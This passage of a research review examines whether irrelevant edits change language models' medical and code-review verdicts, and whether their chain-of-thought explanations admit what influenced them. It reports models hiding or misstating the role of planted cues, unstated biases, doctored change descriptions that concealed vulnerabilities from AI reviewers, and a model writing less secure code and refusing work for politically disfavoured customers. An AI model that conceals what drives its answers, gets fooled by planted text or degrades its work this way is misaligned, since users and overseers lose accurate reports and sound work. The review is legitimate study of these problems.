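DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the content of the edit hardly mattered. In the cases where the physicians' majority held, its accuracy on the visit question fell by 23 points after a gender swap, 24 after gender removal, 21 after an expressive edit and 22 after a hedging edit. Four such different changes would be unlikely to have almost the same effect if the model were reacting to gender or tone. It may have been reacting to any edit at all, or something else may have differed between the original and edited runs. GPT-4o's accuracy seems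 to have depended more on the type of edit, falling by about 3 points after the gender edits and 8 to 9 after the tone edits. But only the patient-written and cancer cases had tone edits, so the difference may partly reflect the cases.

The researchers also compared results for male and female patients. MedGemma's accuracy on the visit question was 8.5 points lower for women than for men. After the researchers swapped the patients' genders, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the cases that had originally described women, even though those cases now described men. If the model had been reacting to the stated gender, the gap should have reversed. It didn't, which suggests that those cases were harder for the model for some other reason.

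In two examples from the benchmark, making the patient sound less certain about symptoms led models to recommend unnecessary care for one patient and too little for the other, a difference that accuracy alone can hide. The first patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. With the less certain wording, all five models went from recommending no tests to recommending some, although most of the physicians saw no need for tests in either version. The second patient had difficulty swallowing during cancer treatment. When the message was changed to mention "some difficulty", four models stopped recommending a visit or tests that most of the physicians thought necessary.

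### Doctors and paraphrases as comparisons

A human comparison group shows whether a model is steadier or less steady than the people who now make the decision. A paraphrase baseline shows whether the model reacts to one particular edit more than to rewording in general. The answers can differ, as these invented flip rates show:

| | Model, after gender swap | Model, after paraphrase | Physicians, after gender swap |
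|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's first model | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| Hospital's second model | 6% | 1% | 6% |

The first model changes its answers four times as often as the physicians do, which is a good reason not to use it, but nothing suggests that gender is the cause. Making it less sensitive to wording would probably help more than training it to ignore gender. The second model changes its answers no more often than the physicians do, but changing the patient's gender affects its answers far more than rewording does. A hospital that compared it only with physicians would miss this bias. The physicians may have the same bias, since research has linked patients' gender to unequal care from doctors.

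Physicians could also read the paraphrases. If a paraphrase changed their recommendations more often than rereading the original did, it probably altered something clinically important and would make a poor baseline. A study with all of these readings would cost more, but it could separate the effect of gender on a model's recommendations from the effect of wording, and compare both with the effects on physicians' recommendations.

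Besides giving steady answers, a medical model has to notice real changes in a patient's condition. In the physician benchmark, a model that always gave the more common answer would have been right about 84% to 86% of the time and would never have flipped. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits vital signs as well as age, gender and ethnicity in a set of 1,001 hospital notes on intensive-care patients. In one example, the patient's heart rate goes from a normal 89 beats per minute to 120, and the model should predict a higher risk of death. The test counts flips and checks whether the predicted risk moves in the right direction.

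### Labels that change care in one direction

The strongest evidence that patient descriptions affect AI medical recommendations is a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. All versions of a case had the same clinical details, but 31 included labels such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation, while one had no sociodemographic label.

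*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments at about six to seven times the comparison rate. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after a correction for the number of comparisons.

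General sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the mental health result. Rewording can change an answer in either direction, so it would be surprising if it led nine different models to make many times more mental health referrals for a set of related labels. The other labels also serve as a rough baseline, because each is a small addition to the same case. If any added phrase had this effect, they should have raised mental health referrals about as much.

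The smaller differences need more care because, like JudiFair's gap between morning and afternoon crimes, they could be slight effects of wording that a very large sample makes statistically significant. A paraphrase baseline and several wordings of each label would help check for this.

Some of the labels may also be medically relevant. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient would have nowhere to recover. The review reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences overall, but a single judgment for all 31 labels is too coarse. Housing is easier to justify as a factor in planning a discharge than income is in deciding whether a patient needs a scan.

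## Do irrelevant changes alter AI judgments about code?

Language models change many of their judgments about code when a tester edits only the text around it or parts that don't affect how it runs, such as comments and variable names. Code offers the clearest case of an irrelevant change because whether two programs behave identically is a mathematical question, and for many edits the answer is certain.

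### Two programs that do the same thing

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text without changing what the program does. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, define it through inputs and outputs. If $f_P(x)$ is the output of program $P$ on input $x$, then $P'$ preserves the semantics of $P$ when

$$f_P(x)=f_{P'}(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

Their full definition also lets $P'$ take extra parameters, as long as these never affect the output. Here is a short function in the language C, followed by a transformed version:

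```c
int total(int *prices, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        sum += prices[i];
    return sum;
}

int f(int *a, int k) {
    int unused = 7;
    int s = 0, j = 0;
    while (j <= k) {
        s = s + a[j];
        j++;
    }
    return s;
}
```

Both functions add up a list of prices. The second has new names, an unused variable, and a `while` loop in place of the `for` loop. Both mistakenly use `<=`, which makes the loop run once too often and read memory past the end of the list. A model that looks for security vulnerabilities should flag both. Changing `<=` to `<` would remove the vulnerability and should change the verdict.

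An edit to code is irrelevant to a verdict only if it preserves the property the verdict is about. For a security verdict, keeping the outputs the same is not always enough. Two functions that check a password can return the same answers, but if one takes slightly longer when the first letters are right, an attacker can use the timing to guess the password letter by letter.

No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but a tester can prove that a particular kind of edit, such as consistent renaming, never changes what a program does. Rao and colleagues accepted less certainty to get more varied edits. They had language models make the edits, then checked that each new program compiled and asked three language models whether it still did the same thing.

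Two programs proven equivalent can still deserve different verdicts if the verdict covers more than behaviour, since a reviewer may fairly reject a program that is hard to maintain. Comments can also be evidence. If a function leaves tax out of a total, a comment may be the only record of whether that was intentional. A reviewer who sees only one function may also learn from a comment that another part of the program has already checked the length of a list.

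### When the program changes but the flaw doesn't

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could still explain a flaw after the code around it had changed. They took 100 programs with five types of flaw from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. After removing comments that gave away the answer, they marked the lines responsible for each flaw and applied 26 kinds of transformation to the rest of the code.

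Ten models said whether each program was vulnerable and why, and GPT-5 compared their explanations with the known cause. On a vulnerable program, a model succeeded only if both its verdict and its explanation were right. The researchers combined the results into an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $R$ is the share of vulnerable programs on which the model succeeded, and $P$ is successes divided by successes plus false alarms. The transformations halved the average score, from 53.5 to 26.8 out of 100. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the average fell less, from 62.0 to 47.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69 to 23 without this help and from 96 to 80 with it.

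Lu and colleagues don't report how often the verdict alone stayed the same, and readers can't work it out from the F1 score. One of their example programs frees a block of memory and then reads from it. Most models explained this flaw correctly in the original program. After the rewrite, DeepSeek-V3 called the program safe, while Llama 3.1 8B still called it vulnerable but cited a different flaw that wasn't there. Both answers lower the F1 score, but a flip rate could detect only failures like DeepSeek-V3's.

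Correct verdicts also often came with faulty reasoning on unmodified code, 36.4% of the time in a separate test on 114 samples from real projects. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that rightly reports that a program uses memory it has already released, but wrongly assumes that a function named `cache_remove` released it. The 36.4% figure relies on GPT-5 to judge the explanations. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the explanations GPT-5 had rejected and found 3% of its decisions wrong, but this check could not show whether it had also accepted faulty explanations.

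The fall in scores doesn't prove that the models had been relying on names and layout. The example grew from one function to four, which made it harder to follow, and a human reviewer might also have made more mistakes. The models may also have seen the Juliet programs in training and failed to recognize the changed versions. Rao and colleagues designed the transformations partly to prevent such recognition, and found that chains of edits lowered a model's accuracy at completing code by an average of 24.67%. Older detectors, however, were vulnerable to surface changes because they had overfitted to variable names and statements that never run, as *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) recounts.

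The equivalence check was also imperfect. In the example Lu and colleagues print, the original program stores 5 in each slot of memory, while the supposedly equivalent version stores 5 + 6, or 11. Both programs have the same flaw, so the correct verdict doesn't change, but they don't do the same thing. The published percentages are also consistent with 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the transformed set, so the comparison may not have been strictly paired.

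### A comment that says "correct code"

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, chose a question that depends only on behaviour: does this program solve the stated problem? They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They deleted all comments from these 2,000 programs and then made six kinds of edit, none of which affected what the programs did. These are GPT-4o's results for the programs in Python:

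| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Added function that never runs | 77.7% | 32.8% |

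The difference between the two columns shows how well GPT-4o told correct programs from incorrect ones, and it stays between 43 and 51 points in every row. The edits mostly changed how often the model accepted programs, whether correct or incorrect, and had much less effect on its ability to tell them apart.

These are net changes, so they give only a minimum for the number of flips. When the comments misdescribed the task, at least 24% of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct programs flipped, a net change that random variation would rarely produce. The effect of an expert author is too small to distinguish from chance here, but the beginner comment made judges harsher in 95% of the combinations of model, language and type of program.

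When a judge can't fully trace a program, a misleading comment might reasonably count against the code, since someone who misunderstood the task may also have failed to solve it. The words "correct code" deserve almost no weight because anyone can write them, but they raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49% to 83%, and of incorrect ones from 17% to 42%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect, when variables had random names of at least two letters. The effect grew with the length of the names, even though people find long random names hard to read. Adding eight functions that never ran raised its acceptance of incorrect programs from 37% to 53%. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may wrongly treat length and obscurity as signs of sophistication.

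The researchers also had Gemini write test cases before giving a verdict. This cut the effect of misleading comments from 11–13 points to about 3, but the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance by 7–8 points. The model's overall accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All six judge models in this experiment are now old. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, although a test with 100 samples could easily have missed a modest effect.

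### The author's reputation and the earlier scan

Newer models do react to information given alongside the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, changing only the prompt. One pair of prompts attributed the code either to a principal security engineer formerly of Google's Project Zero, a well-known security team, or to a newly hired junior developer. Another pair warned either that false alarms cause delays or that missed flaws cause security breaches. A third said an earlier automated scan had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

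The table shows the change in the share of functions flagged, in percentage points, from the reassuring prompt to the alarming one. In each cell, the first number is for vulnerable functions and the second is for harmless ones.

| Model | Junior author | Warning about breaches | Scan marked "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +22 / +23 | +26 / +30 | +28 / +24 |
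| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |

The two numbers in each cell are close, as they were for most of GPT-4o's changes in the contest programs. Across all models and prompts, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 points of extra false alarms. Some of the extra detections were also lucky guesses. Crediting the senior engineer led GPT-5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions that it had passed under both the neutral and junior-author prompts, but it identified the real flaw in only two.

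Claude's small change in the author column is the net result of flips in both directions. When the author became junior, Claude's verdict changed from safe to vulnerable on 12 vulnerable functions and from vulnerable to safe on 15. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that two opposing influences cancelled out. Randomness could produce the same pattern, though, and they don't report how many individual verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. In repeated runs on a smaller sample, neither Claude's nor GPT-5.2's net response to the author was distinguishable from zero.

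Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the code author's experience and the earlier scan may be real evidence. They argue that a sensible reviewer would respond by looking more closely, and so find more real flaws without raising more false alarms. But a reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is safe might reasonably rely on the author's record, which would increase both the real flaws found and the false alarms. The models were nearly in this position, since only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, roughly what random flagging would achieve. The influence of the warnings about delays and breaches is even easier to defend, because they indicate which mistake would do more harm.

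The results are therefore stronger evidence of how little the code itself determined the verdicts than of misplaced respect for senior engineers. Context had more influence where the code was harder to judge. The effect of the author was 17 points for flaws that require tracing a program's state, compared with 9 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern.

### Claims the model can check

Liu and Gao ran a cleaner test, in which the added information could be checked against the code. They gave pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to eleven model configurations, along with notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The researchers compared these with true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note alone couldn't explain the result.

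False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. The models tended to look for a check when the tool reported it missing, but to trust the tool when it reported a check present. If the notes had only changed the models' general willingness to flag code, both kinds of note should have had similar effects. One model recovered 12 points of accuracy when it was asked to verify each note separately and then shown which notes had failed. Another model gained half as much, which was not significant.

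Descriptions of a proposed code change can mislead automated reviewers too. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which doctored descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. The experimenters refined the descriptions through repeated attempts, so the result shows what a determined attacker can do. Ordinary differences in wording may change far fewer verdicts.

### Political words and insecure code

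The words around a request may also affect the code that a model writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" at the start of the prompt. Some versions of the instruction added a customer or a place, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests.

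DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any such addition and in 27.2% of cases for the industrial control system in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but doesn't give the rates.

This experiment measures the quality of the code a model writes, so its figures are not flip rates. A language model graded the security of each program on a five-point scale. A person graded 85 of the programs as a check, and the grading model identified the vulnerable ones with 91% accuracy. The grading model might react to the word "Tibet" if it appeared in the code, and CrowdStrike reports no test for this. DeepSeek-R1's decision whether to help at all is the closest thing to a verdict. It refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning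 the whole program in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 programs for each version of the instruction, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250, the difference is about 20 programs. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons, and this is the largest increase it reports. The wording also changed both the customer and the place. A better comparison would be with an industrial control system in the United States, or one with no stated location.

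CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training has unintended effects on a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. Mentioning them might then make it behave badly in general, including when it writes code. CrowdStrike did not test this possibility. One of its other prompts, which described a customer "run by the Islamic State", could help test it. If mentioning any strongly disliked group makes the code less secure, the cause may be a general negative association, and political training in China would be a less likely explanation.

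## Does a flip show that the stated reasons are false?

A flip can show that an explanation is incomplete, but showing that it is false takes more evidence. Suppose the loan model approves a file for James Smith but denies the same file for Jamal Washington, with the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for his income. If a tester establishes that the name changed the verdict, the explanation is incomplete because it omits the name. The debts may still have mattered a great deal.

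### Did the name cause this flip?

A large set of pairs can show that names affect some verdicts without showing which ones. An explanation is about a single case, so the tester needs evidence about that case, usually from running both versions many times. Suppose the model denies the file in 1 of 10 runs as James Smith and in 8 of 10 as Jamal Washington. About one of the eight denials would probably have happened anyway, and the name accounts for the other seven. If the counts are 4 and 5, the verdict will differ between a single pair of runs half the time, but the name explains few of the denials, if any, so an explanation that doesn't mention it may not have left out anything important.

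Many tests of explanations use a cue, also called a hint, which is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a small Llama model that got a maths problem wrong on its own and right when a cue gave away the answer. Its reasoning the second time looked sound and never mentioned the cue. But one run of each version can't show whether the model would have solved the problem without the cue on another attempt.

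The test in *CRoS* (2026) makes chance flips rarer. It uses questions that the model first answers correctly, adds a cue that points to a wrong answer, and offers no list of options. If there were four options, a model that randomly switched from the right answer would pick the suggested one a third of the time, but it will rarely give that answer by chance without a list.

Even when the cue is clearly the cause, its influence may be hard to locate. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting a model from different points in its written reasoning to see where the cue takes effect. The cue might cause one obvious blunder, or it might slightly bias many sentences, in which case no single sentence would be the natural place to mention it.

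### What counts as mentioning it?

The rule for what counts as mentioning a cue can change the result more than the choice of model does. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to check whether models' written reasoning acknowledged a cue, in 10,276 cases where twelve models had switched to the answer the cue suggested. A search for certain phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the answer depended on the cue, found acknowledgment in 69.7%.

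The gap was widest when the cue was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The search and panel together counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, while Claude counted 53.9%. Models often mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason. The method also changed the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models with the search and panel, but seventh with Claude.

Researchers also disagree about disclaimers. If the loan model writes that the applicant's religion is irrelevant, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, count this as a mention, though they would not count repeating the religion in a summary of the file. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, sort explanations by whether the model relied on the feature, discarded it or left it unmentioned, and they call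 the last two unfaithful. The second rule suits disclaimers better because, if religion did change the verdict, the disclaimer is false, which is worse than not mentioning religion at all.

A model can also mention a cue but misrepresent its role. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan et al. (2026) gave models medical questions with a sentence saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. One model wrote that "colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma", as if it had reached the answer independently and the colleagues agreed. A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment, but a reader would not learn that the colleagues' opinion had changed the answer.

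The result also depends on whether the tester reads the model's thinking or only its final answer. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and users may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a cue had influenced the model. The cue appeared in the thinking but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Final answers are usually much shorter than the thinking, so leaving the cue out of the answer doesn't by itself suggest concealment. But a loan applicant who received only the answer still wouldn't learn about the cue.

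### How often models acknowledge cues

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. These features systematically changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

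Young repeated the test on twelve models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models acknowledged the cues, and the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a more generous standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model, so the two figures don't show that R1 became more candid.

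Each question had only one run without a cue, so some of the switches that Young counted may have happened by chance. The sixth cue provides a rough estimate of how many. It added no text and only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. The last column below estimates the acknowledgment rates, assuming that each cue's total included 186 chance switches and that models acknowledged none of them.

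| Cue | Switches to the suggested answer | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, without 186 chance switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

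The correction matters most for the weakest cue, where more than a quarter of the switches might be due to chance. It doesn't change the main pattern, which is that models acknowledged claims about their own past answers and experts' opinions less often than they acknowledged leaked answers.

Models also seem less likely to mention a correct cue. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar difference in models that interpret images. A correct cue may be easier to leave out because the model can write a valid argument for the answer the cue suggests, and readers couldn't tell from that argument alone that the model had started from the answer.

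### Unmentioned biases

Real loan files rarely contain answer keys. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for ordinary features of a file that change verdicts without appearing among the stated reasons. For each task, a language model read 30 files and proposed features that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. The researchers then added or removed each feature in up to 2,500 files. They call a feature an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions:

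- The flips favour one direction by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test with a threshold adjusted for the number of features.
- The model cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every unmentioned gender bias they found favoured women, and every unmentioned racial bias favoured minority applicants, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic influence and leave others to decide whether it is unfair.

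In one loan file, changing a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's verdict. The stated reason for the rejection was that the debt-to-income ratio was too high, while the explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the flips.

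Religion may not have influenced many of the remaining 87.6% of flips, so we can't conclude that Claude hid its influence in all of them. The size of the effect and its p-value imply roughly 350 flips, of which about 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority one. That is an excess of about 90 in one direction, while the other 260 balance out and may be due to chance. Even a model that cited religion in all 90 excess flips and no others would have a citation rate of only about 26%, which still meets the definition of an unmentioned bias. But Claude cited religion in only about 43 flips, so it must have left religion out of at least half of the 90.

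The researchers also checked their method by instructing a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

### When an omission becomes a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so some influences will always go unmentioned. They argue that if an explanation is merely incomplete, the model should mention the cue on some other attempt. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the $n$ responses that gave the suggested answer. If $c$ of these mention the cue, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses does so is

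$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With a professor's opinion as the cue, this measure reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$ for Google's small Gemma 3 4B model but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the cue was in the metadata or was a mark beside the answer, extra attempts made little difference, so incompleteness is a less convincing explanation in those cases. Even 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can reach it when only 13% of its individual responses mention the cue, and a loan applicant normally gets only one explanation.

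Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can act through written reasoning that never mentions it. In the loan example, the name might lead the model to describe the debts more harshly, and that description might then lead it to deny the loan. The debts would be a real cause of the verdict, but the applicant would not learn why the model judged them so harshly.

They also replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases where the reasoning had omitted the cue, so the reasoning did affect some answers. But reasoning can affect an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Angdembay and colleagues compared human judgments of faithfulness with a related measure, which removes one step at a time and records how much the model's answer distribution changes. Among correct answers, the measure was higher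 on average for reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful (0.41) than for reasoning they had labelled faithful (0.23). This is probably because a model that can solve a problem can fill in a missing step, so removing one changes its answer less than when the model is justifying an answer it got elsewhere.

A flip contradicts some explanations but not others. If the loan model's explanation lists the debts as one factor, approving the same file under another name doesn't contradict it. If the explanation is that anyone with these debts must be denied, the approval shows that the model doesn't follow that rule.

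*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* contains a clear example of the second kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The experimenters ran each version only once, so the change could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

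Sometimes a reader can see that the reasons don't support the verdict without a second version of the case. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a model's response that said a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. They call such reasoning inconsistent and suggest treating it as a warning sign that something unmentioned may have influenced the answer. ICE-GUARD's rationale check would miss this because it compares the two rationales in a pair with each other, not with their verdicts.

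### Removing the stated reason

A more direct test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* did this for rejected patients in its clinical-trial experiment. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5 changed its verdict in 59.5% of cases and the older GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. With other prompts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 26.6% to 61.1% of cases.

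The stated reasons were not necessarily false in the other 35% to 40% of cases. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the edited records judged only about 80% of the edits valid. GPT-4.1's verdict would have changed on about 81% of the valid edits if it changed on none of the faulty ones, and on about 56% if it changed on all of them. The records were also synthetic, and the experimenters tested only rejections.

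A patient may also fail several requirements at once. If a model rejects someone for having the wrong stage of cancer and doesn't mention a kidney problem, correcting the stage won't make the patient eligible. The stated reason was true, but it wasn't the only one. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1 to list everything that would have to change for the patient to qualify, but this raised the rate for that system only from 48.9% to 57.7%. If a model still rejects the patient after valid edits fix everything on such a list, either the list was incomplete or the items on it didn't determine the verdict. Repeated runs on the edited record would help rule out chance.

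A change of verdict isn't conclusive either. When a tester removes the problem that a model gave as its reason for rejecting a patient, the model might accept the patient only because the person now seems healthier overall. To check, the tester could instead remove an equally serious problem that the model had not mentioned. If that changed the verdict just as often, the test would not show that the stated reason mattered more than the other problem.

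### Explanations as predictions

Critics of cue tests say the tests depend on a weakness that is disappearing. If a model ignores the professor's opinion, its answer doesn't change, and there is no influence for it to acknowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. Some models still have this weakness. The cues in Young's experiment succeeded between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models, was the most easily influenced. But the objection does apply to any model that resists planted cues, and such a model could still explain its other decisions poorly.

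The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is meant to avoid this problem. Its observer is another language model, which sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

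Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A negative score means the explanations misled the observer.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs used real records of people, such as patients or employees, that differed in at most two features. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The average NSG was lowest, at 6.0%, for moral dilemmas like the one with the car.

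The researchers tested whether this help came from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing its explanations with ones from models in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Claude models averaged 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those from other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible argument for the answer, which another model could supply without access to the first model's processing.

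In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model's explanations helped both human participants and AI judges predict its answers to follow-up questions. The gain averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. It also varied with the type of follow-up question. Justifications written after the answer helped the judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it. So an explanation can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

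### When the model is merely unstable

A prediction score can also fall even if the explanations are no worse. If a model answers a question one way 60% of the time and the other way 40% of the time, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this in October 2026, after training three small reasoning models in various ways to write shorter reasoning. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The change in NSG correlated strongly (0.87) with the change in how consistently a model repeated its own answers, and less strongly (0.46) with the change in the length of its reasoning.

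In one setting, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patients' records. Before the training, it relied mainly on blood glucose and named glucose as the deciding factor. It predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After the training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor, and glucose still affected its answers, but NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

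The explanations are still partly at fault, because a prediabetic patient who reads that glucose decided the matter will not suspect that another run might well have given the opposite answer. But since the model hadn't named the wrong factor, the remedy would be to make the verdicts steadier or to state the uncertainty. By contrast, cue tests on the same models still revealed when a user's known opinions had influenced an answer, even when the reasoning was about 70% shorter. The influence of the medical cues became much harder to detect only under the tightest length limit.

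### Flip rate and the strength of the edit

All these tests depend on how much the edit should matter to the stated reasoning. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, proposed in September 2026 to grade each edit from 0 to 3 and calculate a separate flip rate for each grade $s$:

$$\text{FR}(s)=\frac{\text{flips among edits of strength } s}{\text{number of edits of strength } s}$$

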